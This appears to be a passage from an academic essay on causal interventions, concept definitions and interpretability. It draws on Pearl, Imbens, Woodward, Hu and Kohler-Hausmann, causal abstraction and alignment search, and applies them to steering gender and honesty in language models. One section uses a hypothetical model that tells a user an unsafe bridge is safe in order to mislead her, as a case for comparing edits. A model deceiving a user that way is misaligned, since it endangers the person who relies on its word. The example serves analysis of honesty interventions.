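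Suppose that diets affect life expectancy only by lowering cholesterol, and that each unit of reduction adds 0.05 years of life. A diet that lowers cholesterol by 10 units should add 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 years. A new diet that lowers it by 20 units should add a whole year, and researchers can predict this before they have any data on how long people on the diet live. If cholesterol had no effect on life expectancy, developing such diets would be pointless. If the first diet added two years, most of the benefit would have to come from effects other than lowering cholesterol. Predictions like these make claims about do(cholesterol = x) testable, if only indirectly. Pearl compares this to the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

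Cholesterol is an awkward example, however, because LDL and HDL have opposite effects on the heart. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* concludes for this reason that total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause of heart disease. Pearl could say something similar. He thinks that obesity should ideally be described by a list of several factors, and that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", has a range of effects rather than one. "Raise total cholesterol by 20" looks like an action of that sort. So the do-operator settles how a variable gets its value (by nature, with no side effects), but not what the value consists of, and someone has to choose a suitable variable first.

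### Imbens's reply

In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2020), the economist Guido Imbens writes that he doesn't know what do(obesity = x) means if the effect depends on the mechanism and the expression doesn't name one. He also doubts that we should care about it. Governments can encourage exercise or pay for surgery, but they can't suddenly make obese people like people who aren't obese.

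He recalls a similar discussion about the effect of child poverty in a course he taught with Donald Rubin in 1995. They considered the question ill-posed, because moving poor children into richer families is very different from giving their own families money. The discussion eventually led to a study of lottery winners.

Imbens also has a more practical complaint. A researcher estimating the effect of obesity from survey data has to decide whether to compare people with the same diet. The researcher should do so if diet influenced both their weight and their health. But if their weight changed their diet, which then changed their health, the comparison would remove part of the effect. Imbens thinks it is hard to tell which applies until someone describes a particular intervention and when it happens.

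Pearl replied on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice that requiring causes to be manipulable is "an unnecessary restriction". Economists of an earlier generation would have written an equation for earthquake damage as a function of intensity without asking whether anyone could manipulate an earthquake.

Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, worked out when it matters how a variable is manipulated. Suppose obesity raises a person's risk of cancer by 4 percentage points, and inactivity raises it by another 3 through a route that doesn't involve weight. Any procedure that makes people obese and affects cancer only through obesity will raise the risk by 4 points, which is the effect of Pearl's do(obesity). Making people obese by keeping them inactive will raise the risk by 7 points, of which only 4 are the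 effect of do(obesity).

Etievant and Viallon think that most causes of obesity that people can change, such as diet and physical activity, also affect cancer directly. This supports Imbens on policy, but it also shows that Pearl's quantity can have a definite value even when no available procedure produces it. That value is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. Imbens says that causal diagrams can provide the answers "if you tell me how the world works", and nobody can yet do that in enough detail for obesity.

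### Fat-handed interventions

James Woodward, in a 2003 book, gave conditions that a manipulation must meet if it is to show that X causes Y. Anna's coffee illustrates them. Suppose a friend tosses a coin every afternoon and gives Anna coffee on heads and none on tails. The toss is an intervention on her coffee drinking, with respect to her sleep, if

- it changes whether she drinks coffee;
- it overrides her usual reasons for drinking coffee, such as a busy day;
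- it affects her sleep only through the coffee;
- it is unrelated to anything else that affects her sleep.

A friend who gave her coffee only on busy days would violate the last condition. If heads also meant a long evening in a noisy café, the toss would violate the third, because the noise and the late night could also affect her sleep. Philosophers call such an intervention *fat-handed* because it changes other causes of the outcome along with the intended one.

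Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, argue that interventions on psychological states are typically fat-handed. A psychologist can't directly change somebody's feeling of being in control. She has to give instructions or set tasks, which will probably also affect the person's motivation, attention and anxiety. Research on "ego depletion", for example, asked whether self-control runs down with use. In some experiments, people had to resist eating cookies and then worked on a difficult puzzle. If they did badly, the cause might have been weaker self-control or annoyance at having to resist the cookies. Psychologists can't easily check which, because they know about these states only through behaviour and what people report.

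Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, adds that such interventions are "soft", meaning that they influence a state without overriding its usual causes, which violates the second of Woodward's conditions. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, is more optimistic about causes in psychology. He argues that psychology explains behaviour by describing how it would have differed if an intervention had altered a person's psychological state, and he takes many of his examples from research on perception. The two positions are compatible, since such an explanation could be true even if experimenters rarely manage to change one state at a time.

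### Does full access to a network help?

Neither obstacle that Eronen and Bringmann describe applies to activations. An experimenter can set any activation in a network directly, leave the others at that layer unchanged, and record everything that happens afterwards. Setting a projection to 0.5 at layer 40 meets all four of Woodward's conditions, provided the experimenter doesn't use the prompt to decide when to do it. The edit fixes the projection, overrides whatever value the text would have produced, and affects the output only through the projection. Adding a vector is a softer intervention, but its effect is equally easy to compute.

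Imbens's complaint about unknown models doesn't apply here either, because a network's equations are in a file. Pearl imagined that "Lady Nature" could raise the fat content of a muscle by 1% without touching anything else. People who edit activations can make this kind of isolated change in a network. Pearl's view therefore seems right at the level of activations: do(h = h′), which replaces the activation h with another vector h′, is a fully defined intervention regardless of how h′ came about.

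This still leaves do(honesty = high) undefined. We computed do(C = 1) for Anna by replacing the equation for coffee, but a network has no equation for honesty to replace. Someone has to supply a rule that turns "honesty = high" into particular activations, because the file doesn't contain one.

Even with full access, it can be unclear how to intervene on a psychological concept, because the concept may cover several phenomena. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) discusses "impaired concentration", a common symptom of mental disorders. Some patients mean that their mind goes blank, others that unwanted thoughts interrupt them, and others that they drift off the subject. Eronen argues that these are separate phenomena that are only superficially similar and have different causes and effects. A psychologist who could set every neuron would still have to decide which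 of these phenomena to change. "Honesty" may have the same problem if not asserting falsehoods and admitting uncertainty turn out to depend on different things inside a model.

The same edit can therefore be a clean intervention on an activation but a fat-handed intervention on honesty. Suppose adding a vector makes a model both more honest and more cautious, and the added caution reduces false statements because the model says less. All of the edit's effect on the output passes through the activation, but some of it comes from caution rather than honesty. Whether a particular vector has side effects like this has to be measured.

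Overriding a trait's usual causes may also be the wrong way to intervene on it. Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, discusses John Campbell's objection to applying Woodward's account to psychology, which is that cutting a belief off from its usual causes would cut it off from the person's reasons for it. Cutting off the usual causes seems harmless for an applicant's gender, since the model's encoding can represent the applicant as a woman whatever caused it. But an honest speaker's assertions depend on what she has reason to think true. An edit that made a model say certain true things regardless of its evidence would damage its honesty, even if every test answer was correct.

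### A rule for setting a concept

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the kind of explicit rule that do(honesty = high) lacks. Their main example of a concept is whether a verb is singular or plural. After "The kids", a model should prefer "walk" to "walks". They add this concept to the causal diagram as an extra variable C, which depends on the text so far and influences the activation. They acknowledge that this departs from how language models work, since a real model's activation normally depends on the text alone.

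They then split each activation into a *concept part*, which lies along a direction that a standard method for linear erasure finds, and a remainder at right angles to it. To make the next verb singular, the rule is:

1. Keep the remainder of the current activation.
2. Find another text whose next verb is singular, and take the concept part of its activation.
3. Add the two together and let the model predict the next word.
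4. Repeat this for many such texts and average the predictions.

In symbols, if g is the activation for one of the other texts,

p(word | do(C = c)) = average of p(word | remainder of h + concept part of g), over texts with value c

Suppose a model's activation for the sentence "The engineer said that", followed by "he" or "she", is (1, 2). The first number is the remainder, which represents the occupation. The second is the concept part, which is positive for "he" and negative for "she". Suppose also that three other texts that continue with "she" have concept parts of −3, −2 and −1.

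| Concept part taken from the other text | New activation | Probability of "she" |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | (1, −3) | 0.95 |
| −2 | (1, −2) | 0.90 |
| −1 | (1, −1) | 0.55 |
| Average of the three predictions | | 0.80 |

The rule gives "she" a probability of 0.80. Setting the concept part to its average value, −2, would give 0.90. These differ because the model's predictions don't change in proportion to the activation. Both procedures could reasonably be called "setting the pronoun to feminine", so the rule makes the intervention definite by choosing between them. The choice of texts also affects the probability, which would be 0.95 with only the first text.

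### Four criteria for a good split

How well the rule works depends on how good the split is. Guerner and colleagues propose four criteria, stated in terms of *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options.

- *Erasure*: the remainder has no information about the concept.
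- *Encapsulation*: the concept part has all of it.
- *Containment*: the concept part has no other information about the next word.
- *Stability*: the remainder keeps all of that other information.

Erasure is difficult when the concept is correlated with other information in the text. Suppose half the texts are about engineers and half about nurses, and "he" follows in 90% of the texts about engineers and 10% of those about nurses. The occupation then provides 0.53 bits of information about the pronoun. The remainder represents the occupation, so it would fail the test for erasure even if the model used only the concept part to choose pronouns. It would pass only if the occupation were deleted too.

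Guerner and colleagues avoid this by pairing each remainder with concept parts from unrelated texts, as if the two were independent, and then checking what the model would write. Engineers now come with masculine and feminine concept parts equally often. If the model chooses the pronoun from the concept part alone, the occupation provides 0 bits of information about the pronoun, and the split passes. If the model instead chooses at random whenever the occupation and the concept part point to different pronouns, it will write "he" for 75% of the engineers and 25% of the nurses. The occupation will then provide 0.19 bits, and the split should fail because the model is using the occupation to choose the pronoun.

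They converted the criteria into scores, with 1 being perfect. Their second concept was grammatical gender in French, where adjectives agree with nouns.

| Score | English verbs, GPT-2 | English verbs, Llama 2 | French gender, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The split does little damage to other information, but the concept part contains only about half of the information about English verbs and a third of that about French gender. (Estimation error presumably explains the score above 1.)

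The rule nevertheless worked well for English verbs. It made both models prefer the requested form almost as often as they preferred the correct form when unedited. For French gender, it did worse than erasing the concept part. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to the French model, which was smaller and had less training data. So the rule can control a concept even when the split is imperfect, but it isn't guaranteed to.

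Applying this method to honesty would require texts in which honesty is high. For verbs, Guerner and colleagues could take the labels from grammar, using lists of pairs such as "walks" and "walk". No list of words separates honest continuations from dishonest ones, since the same sentence can be honest in one conversation and a lie in another. A researcher could take the concept parts from conversations in which the model plays an honest persona, or from ones in which it admits a mistake. Each choice gives do(honesty = high) an exact meaning, but the network's equations don't show that the two meanings are the same or that either one captures honesty.

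### Are the two parts independent?

Guerner and colleagues write that the independence they assume "likely never holds" in practice. They don't think this matters for the criteria, because they use the assumption to identify the right split, not to describe the model's ordinary activations.

A perfect correlation between the concept part and the remainder doesn't rule out the intervention either. Anna's coffee and workload were also perfectly correlated, but we could still use the equation for her sleep to work out the effect of coffee on a quiet day. The intervention do(C = c) requires *modularity*, meaning that one variable can change without directly changing the others. A network's later layers can compute an output from any combination of remainder and concept part, including combinations that no text has ever produced.

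The danger is that people will misinterpret the result. Suppose a model has only processed texts about male engineers. The activation (1, −2) combines an engineer's remainder with a feminine concept part, and the network will compute an output from it. But a real text about a woman who is an engineer might produce a different activation, perhaps with a different remainder too. The output would then correctly show what the network does with (1, −2) but be a poor guide to how the model treats women engineers.

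Researchers can test this for represented attributes by comparing the effect of editing the activations with the effect of changing the text. Guerner and colleagues did this with restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the quality of the food. They tested whether editing the activations would change a classifier's rating in the same way as rewriting the review, and scored the direction of the change on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no relation. For five-star ratings by BERT, their rule improved the score from 0.77, for plain erasure, to 0.58. For GPT-2 the score went from 1.00 to 0.99, so the direction in which the edit moved the rating had almost no relation to the direction in which a rewritten review would move it.

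For an applicant's gender, the comparison also depends on what the rewritten text is allowed to change. Guerner and colleagues' rule would change only the concept part and keep the remainder, including the engineer's occupation. A defender of the constitutive view would object that a person's occupation, and how others treat her in it, may be part of what gender is.

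## The view that gender cannot be separated from what constitutes it

Lily Hu, a philosopher, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, don't think sex is a separate item that could stay the same while everything connected with it changed. A causal model treats it as one, and they think this is the main problem, rather than whether anyone can manipulate sex or race.

### The argument from modularity

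Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, start with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. Pearl's diagram has two routes from sex to admission, one through the choice of department and one direct:

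department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

Pearl treats the direct route as intentional discrimination. To measure it, we set everyone's department to mathematics and compare admissions for the two values of sex. This assumes modularity, since replacing the first equation has to leave the second unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that it would. (They use "sex" for the social grouping that other writers call gender, and they intend the argument to cover race too.) In outline, they argue that:

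1. A causal model can isolate the effect of sex only if it is modular.
2. Sex, as a social status, consists partly of things that the model lists as its effects, such as the subjects people expect women to study, the work women do and the way others treat them.
3. Changing those things therefore changes the status itself, and nobody can change the status while holding all of them fixed.
4. So no intervention changes sex alone, and "the effect of sex alone" doesn't refer to anything.

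The second step is controversial. Suppose men and women began applying to mathematics at the same rate. In Pearl's model, the admissions committee would respond to the word "female" on a form exactly as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the word might then mean something different, because mathematics would no longer be what they call "a male-y thing".

Pearl could accept this and add a variable for the committee's expectations. That reply fails only if the expectations are part of sex rather than something sex affects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that they are by imagining an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes. Rejecting people for their earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but it wouldn't be discrimination in the sense that matters for sex, because little else in anyone's life depends on earlobes. If society began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics,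 rejecting them would become discriminatory. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the social facts must be part of the category.

That conclusion seems too strong. Pushing someone is worse at the edge of a cliff than on a lawn because of the cliff, but the cliff isn't part of the push. Similarly, social facts could explain what is wrong with rejecting women without being part of what sex is. The example does show that an effect of a bodily trait isn't enough for discrimination.

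### Causing and constituting

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate the difference between causes and constituents. John's parents raised him as a Catholic, and this caused him to become one. His going to Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what his being a Catholic *consists in*. The upbringing came first and could have failed to make him a Catholic, whereas the worship and belief don't come before or after his being one. We couldn't change whether John was a Catholic while keeping his beliefs, worship and Church membership exactly as they are, because there would be nothing left to change.

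Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the papacy and the Mass help to constitute Catholicism, even if not every Catholic accepts them. Clara, a Catholic in another of their examples, rejects the Pope and hasn't been to Mass since she was six. Her absence from Mass doesn't change Catholicism, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would be a different religion.

### Thin and thick accounts of social construction

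People who agree that society constructs gender and race can still disagree about how much of the category is social. On a *thin* account, the category is a trait of the body or ancestry that people in a society treat as important. Lower pay and extra police attention are effects of having the trait. On a *thick* account, to belong to the category is to occupy a social position. *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* defines a person's race as the social position that the person occupies because of particular physical traits and that certain statistical regularities indicate. This definition is meant to explain when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race.

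The philosopher Sally Haslanger's definition of gender is also thick. In her sense, someone is a woman if

- people regularly take her to have bodily features that they regard as evidence of a female's role in reproduction;
- the dominant ideas of her society mark out people with those features for positions that are in fact subordinate;
- this contributes to her being subordinate in at least one respect, such as pay or legal standing.

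Haslanger offers this as a concept for fighting injustice and doesn't claim that it captures ordinary usage. Other philosophers hold that women are simply adult human females, and would reject the second step of the argument from modularity. On Haslanger's definition, changing a woman's gender while keeping her social position the same would be contradictory. But the definition's last condition is a causal claim that the perceived features contribute to her position, and an experiment could test this by changing what people perceive.

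Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived*, argue that perception can be thick too. In one experiment they cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent when they took the person pushing to be Black. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of two people with no previous arrests, one Black and one white. The usual analysis compares

Y(Black, no arrests) with Y(white, no arrests)

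as if "no arrests" meant the same thing in both files. A prosecutor who knows that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may find the first clean record more surprising. Making the files the same in one respect has made them different in another.

### Discrimination as a moral judgement

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) calls discrimination a *thick ethical concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. "Coward" is another, whereas "bad" only evaluates. In her account, an act is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying this definition requires a theory of what the category is and a theory of what treatment is fair given what the category is.

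She imagines an island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. A visiting anthropologist could take away a Royal's cape and stick and find that people stopped making way. The anthropologist would have found a cause, but could describe the behaviour as deference only by knowing what a Royal was on that island.

Résumé experiments still count as evidence of discrimination in this account because they show employers violating a widely shared rule that people with equal credentials deserve equal treatment. A harder case is one where prosecutors charge white people more often than Black people who have identical arrest records. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is discrimination only if prosecutors ought to ignore the different risks of arrest that the two groups face, and we can't determine that from statistics alone.

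The moral question therefore arises when researchers choose what to hold fixed, so they have good reason to state their moral assumptions. This doesn't undermine the causal result, because the prosecutors' decisions still depend on what is in the files, whatever we call that dependence.

### Suspending judgement about race

Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, takes the milder position that we should suspend judgement on whether race is a cause. This is a claim about evidence, because Tolbert argues that studies of race often fail to meet two of the conditions for causal inference.

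One is *positivity*, which requires every kind of person in a comparison to have some chance of receiving each treatment:

Pr(A = a | X = x) > 0

Here A is the treatment and X is the set of characteristics that the researcher adjusts for. If everyone in one racial group were poor and everyone in the other were rich, no amount of data could separate the effect of race from that of wealth. Tolbert points out that this is awkward for views like Haslanger's, because the more thoroughly a society subordinates a group, the fewer comparisons researchers can use to estimate the effects of subordination.

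A critic might say that wealth is an effect of race, so researchers shouldn't adjust for it. Tolbert replies that, on such views, differences in wealth also help to create and maintain racial groups, so causation runs both ways.

The other condition is that the treatment be unambiguous. In American income statistics, "Black" covers both recent immigrants from Nigeria, who are often highly educated, and the descendants of enslaved people. Like "total cholesterol", the label combines parts that may have different effects. Tolbert thinks researchers can study the parts, such as ancestry, immigration history and wealth, while suspending judgement about the whole.

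Positivity is much less of a problem for a language model, because an experimenter can write a résumé for a woman with any career and can set the model's activations to any combination of values. But it is still ambiguous which parts to count as gender.

### What belongs to a model's concept of gender

A model trained on human text learns that some pronouns, names, occupations and styles of writing tend to occur together. Of these, pronouns seem the most likely to be part of its concept of gender, since a model that didn't connect "she" with women would hardly have the concept. Names seem almost as likely to be part of it.

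Occupations are harder to classify. If every nurse in the training text had been a man, a model could still have learned to use "she" correctly, which suggests that nursing is only correlated with gender. A defender of the thick account could reply that gender, like Catholicism, would survive the loss of any one practice but not the loss of all of them. The case for including style is weakest, although some people would say that expectations about how women write are also part of gender.

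Anyone who builds an erasure method must first decide whether gender can be separated from what constitutes it, because choosing the texts commits them to an answer. For example, a toy model's activations might contain two numbers. The first is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, as indicated by names and pronouns. The second is 1 for an engineer and −1 for a nurse. Half the texts are about men, of whom 90% are engineers, and half are about women, of whom 90% are nurses.

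The average activation is (1, 0.8) for men and (−1, −0.8) for women, so the difference is (2, 1.6), which includes occupation. If the researcher compares only male and female engineers, the difference is (2, 0), which doesn't. Projecting out each direction gives:

| Applicant | Before | After removing (2, 0) | After removing (2, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, engineer | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.1, 0.1) |
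| Woman, engineer | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.9, 1.1) |
| Man, nurse | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0.9, −1.1) |
| Woman, nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) |

Removing (2, 0) makes the two engineers identical. This removes gender on a thin account, but on a thick account some of it remains, and guessing gender from the second number would be right 90% of the time. Removing (2, 1.6) makes the typical man and the typical woman nearly identical but still separates the two engineers, so it suits neither account. If occupation is part of gender, the edit has to remove both numbers, and a model that screens résumés could then no longer distinguish an engineer from a nurse.

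The choice between a thin and a thick account of gender also affects how we judge real methods. The nonlinear erasure method described earlier made it harder for a probe to recover people's professions as well. On a thin account that is damage, but on a thick account it might be part of erasing gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers who study people to decide which features belong to perceived race before deciding which to hold fixed. Hanna (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the related complaint that methods for making algorithms fair treat race as a fixed attribute and neglect the institutions and relationships behind it.

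Editing the activations for one applicant changes how the model classifies her, but the associations between men and mathematics remain in the model's weights. Similarly, when Clara skips Mass, her habits change but Catholicism continues. It would be misleading to say that such an edit had removed the model's *concept* of gender. Running the edit on every text would come closer to removing it.

If a model's representation of gender is thick, an edit to later layers may also miss some of it. Attention carries information from an applicant's name to later words, so the model may encode "captain of the chess team" differently for Maria and for Mark. Removing a gender direction from layer 40 onwards could leave that difference in place. Researchers can test for this by swapping the names and comparing the edited activations at those words.

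A constructivist can still measure discrimination. In *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, Rose (2022) describes decision-makers who use what they observe to judge a person's social identity, and recommends measuring how much that perceived identity differs between people. For a model, this would mean measuring how much changing a name changes the model's encoding of gender. Suppose one swap raises the probability that a probe assigns to "woman" from 10% to 90%, and another raises it from 40% to 60%. If each swap lowers the interview rate by 2 percentage points, the response to perceived gender would appear four times as strong in the second case as in the first, assuming that the names matter only through perceived gender.

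### Does the argument extend to honesty?

Whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker believes, asserts and intends her listener to think, and perhaps on what she discloses. Nobody could make a speaker more honest without changing at least one of these, so the third step of the argument also applies to honesty.

This view causes fewer problems for honesty than for gender. Researchers who study bias want to change gender while holding an applicant's occupation fixed, which is impossible if occupation is part of gender. Researchers who want an honest model are usually happy for its assertions to change. But the view makes it harder to explain a model's answers by its honesty. If giving sincere answers is part of being honest, we can't treat honesty as a separate event that causes the answers. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a glass that broke because it was fragile, where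 the explanation refers to the structure of the glass. Saying that a model answered sincerely because it is honest also refers to something about the model, but doesn't specify what.

Separating the constituents also shows how different two apparently successful edits can be. Suppose a model represents a bridge as unsafe but tells a user that it is safe in order to mislead her. Treat what the model represents as true as its belief. An edit might change any of the following:

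| What changes | What the model does after the edit |
|---|---|
| Assertion | Says that the bridge is unsafe |
| Belief | Represents the bridge as safe, and still says so |
| Disclosure | Declines to discuss the bridge |
| Intent | Still says that the bridge is safe, but no longer in order to mislead |

If lying means asserting what one believes to be false in order to deceive, all four edits stop the lie, but only the first gets the model to tell the user what she needs to know. The second is especially awkward because it makes the model's assertions match its beliefs by making one of those beliefs false.

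Honesty is less social than gender as Haslanger defines it, since a model doesn't become honest when people treat it as honest. But honesty still depends on norms. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who coined the term "thick ethical concept", listed "lie" among his examples. A model that keeps another customer's password secret isn't being dishonest, because the user has no right to know it, and a researcher couldn't discover that from the model's activations.

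### Would the argument rule out temperature?

The argument from modularity may prove too much. The temperature of a pan of water consists in the motion of its molecules, so nobody can change the temperature while holding that motion fixed. Hot water still burns people, and we can test this by letting the motion change with the temperature and holding fixed only things that aren't part of temperature, such as how long a hand stays in the water. An intervention on gender could likewise change its constituents and hold everything else fixed. The fourth step of the argument would then fail, because the change in those constituents would be part of the intervention rather than a side effect.

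Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably reply that some changes to the parts produce a different thing. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves something that isn't water, and its behaviour tells us little about water. They think a social category with different constituents might also have quite different effects. They could add that a pan of water at 90 degrees burns a hand whichever molecules are moving fastest, whereas a change in gender could involve names, careers or treatment by others, and each might affect hiring differently.

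This is a good reply, but making it means giving up the claim that a property can't be a cause if we can't separate it from its constituents. Researchers would instead have to say what gender consists of and show that different ways of changing it have the same effect on the outcome. They can at least try to do both for a language model, and the abstraction view makes this requirement a formal condition.

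## The view that a concept is a higher-level description of many activations

Suppose researchers train a bird to peck at red things, and it pecks at a crimson button. It pecked because the button was crimson, and also because it was red. These explanations don't compete, since being crimson is one way of being red. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce *causal abstraction*, a mathematical account of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. On this view, gender or honesty may be a higher-level description of a network's activations, just as red is a higher-level description of crimson.

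### Intervening and translating

The fine model of the bird has a variable for the exact shade of the button (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) and another for whether the bird pecks. The coarse model replaces the shade with just "red" or "blue". An *alignment* translates the fine model into the coarse one. Here it maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

To test the alignment, we compare two calculations:

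- Intervene, then translate. In the fine model, we change the button from crimson to cyan. The bird doesn't peck, which translates to "no peck".
- Translate, then intervene. "Crimson to cyan" translates to "red to blue". We make that change in the coarse model, and the result is again "no peck".

The alignment is *causally consistent* if the two calculations agree for every intervention it covers:

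translation of (result of intervention i in the fine model) = result of (translation of i) in the coarse model

We can write down an alignment between any two models, but it is much harder to find one that is consistent. If the bird pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet, the same alignment would fail, because painting a blue button red would have two different results depending on the shade, and the coarse model allows only one. "Red" would then be a poor variable for explaining this bird's behaviour, even though the colours had not changed.

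Total cholesterol fails for the same reason when the outcome is heart disease. Mossé and colleagues also allow a looser standard, under which an alignment is approximately consistent if nearly all the fine-grained changes have effects close to the average effect.

### Race as a cause and as a social construction

Mossé and colleagues apply this to race. Their fine-grained model describes a person's appearance, ancestry, name, schooling, work and social relations, and the alignment comes from a theory of what race consists of. Intervening on someone's race means changing enough of these features that the alignment assigns the person a different race. Race causes an outcome if such a change alters that outcome.

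This is meant as a reply to the argument from modularity. A single model that listed "red" and "crimson" as separate causes would not be modular, because nobody can change a button from red to blue while keeping it crimson. Mossé and colleagues therefore put race and its constituents in separate models and require modularity only within each. They accept that nobody can change a person's race while holding all its constituents fixed, but they think we should expect this when one description summarises another.

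The reply also has an advantage over Weinberger's account of signals, because it allows a name to be part of race and still be varied by an experimenter. Kohler-Hausmann worried that sending enough applications from "Jamal" might change what the name means to employers in a city. Mossé and colleagues answer that an alignment may depend on how common a name is, but that a small experiment can reasonably ignore this.

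For résumé experiments they need a second alignment, which discards everything about a person that isn't on the résumé. Many different people could have the same résumé. Those who could have Greg's are mostly white, and those who could have Jamal's are mostly Black. If both alignments are consistent, then

P(callback | do(white)) − P(callback | do(Black)) = P(callback | do(Greg's résumé)) − P(callback | do(Jamal's résumé))

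Nobody can measure the left-hand side directly, but Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment measured differences like the one on the right.

To use the equation, researchers must assume that particular features make up race and that different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect. They usually leave these assumptions unstated. For example, a researcher could change "Greg" to "Jamal", or "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. If the new name lowers the callback rate by 3 points and the new university lowers it by 8, "the effect of race on callbacks" has no single value until someone decides how to combine the two.

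Mossé and colleagues concede that this decision is partly moral, as are the decisions about how much inconsistency to tolerate and whom to compare. They imagine a man and a woman attending job interviews with identical résumés, both wearing skirts and make-up. Although only gender seems to differ, the experiment compares a woman who follows the norms of dress with a man who breaks them. That might be the right comparison if we think employers should treat these two people alike. A researcher can regard dress as part of gender and still hold it fixed, because what gender consists of and which comparison matters are separate questions.

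A similar issue divided the US Supreme Court in *Bostock*, a 2020 case about an employer who fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, while the dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Mossé and colleagues suggest that gender might need four values here, because men and women may each conform to gender norms or not. If employers treat conforming and non-conforming men very differently, a variable with only the values "man" and "woman" will be inconsistent.

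They don't claim to have shown that résumé experiments meet these conditions, and they leave open whether any plausible alignment for race is even approximately consistent across settings. A critic could fairly say that the framework turns the whole dispute into one about which alignment to choose. This is still an improvement, because an alignment makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

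### Swapping activations between two runs

Nobody has a complete fine-grained model of an employer. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that researchers know the fine-grained model of a neural network perfectly but lack a coarse one that people can understand.

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) test a proposed coarse model with *interchange interventions*. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source. She then runs the base again, but replaces part of its activation with the corresponding part from the source. If that part corresponds to a variable in the coarse model, the network's output should match what the coarse model gives for the base when she sets that variable to its value for the source.

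They illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two yes-or-no inputs, p and q, and answers "yes" only if both are "yes". With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", it computes

H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "yes" if H₁ + H₂ is more than 1.8. The coarse model has one variable for p and one for q. It seems natural to align p with H₁ and q with H₂.

Let the base be p = 0, q = 1 and the source be p = 1, q = 1. Copying p from the source makes both inputs 1 in the coarse model, so the answer should be "yes". In the network, copying H₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is "no". The alignment fails, even though the network gets every ordinary question right.

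The problem is that the network has rotated the inputs by 20 degrees, so p is spread across both numbers and lies along a direction in the activations. If the experimenter rotates the activations back, swaps the first coordinate, and rotates them forward again, H₁ becomes 0.60 and H₂ becomes 1.28. The total is 1.88, and the answer is "yes", as the coarse model predicts.

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, *distributed alignment search*, starts with an arbitrary rotation and adjusts it step by step so that more swaps produce the output the coarse model predicts. The usual measure of success is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the coarse model's.

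They found rotations with 100% accuracy in two tasks, but the rotations revealed different kinds of representation. In the first task, a network judged whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. It had a representation of "these two match" that didn't break down into representations of the two objects. In the second, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another. The search seemed to find a variable for whether one word implied another (as "dog" implies "mammal"), but this variable actually encoded the identities of the two words. An apparent gender variable could likewise encode the applicant's name, from which later layers compute the gender.

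*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) applied alignment search to Gemma and LLaMA models making university admissions and hiring decisions. For admissions, accuracy was no better than chance at the start of the network, and the researchers think the models begin to gather information about race around layer 5. Restricting the search to fewer dimensions removed bias better, because swapping fewer dimensions interfered less with everything else.

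### Two activation patterns for "female"

An alignment usually maps many activations to one value of a concept. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses the mathematical term *fibre* for the set of activations that share a value. The intervention "set gender to female" is well defined only if every activation in the "female" fibre has the same effect.

Take a model that screens résumés and stores gender in two numbers, one that responds to the applicant's name and one that responds to pronouns in a reference letter. The alignment counts an applicant as male if the sum of the numbers is positive and as female if it is negative. Two models might use the numbers differently to compute the probability of an interview, in percent:

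Model A: 50 + 5 × (name number) + 5 × (pronoun number)

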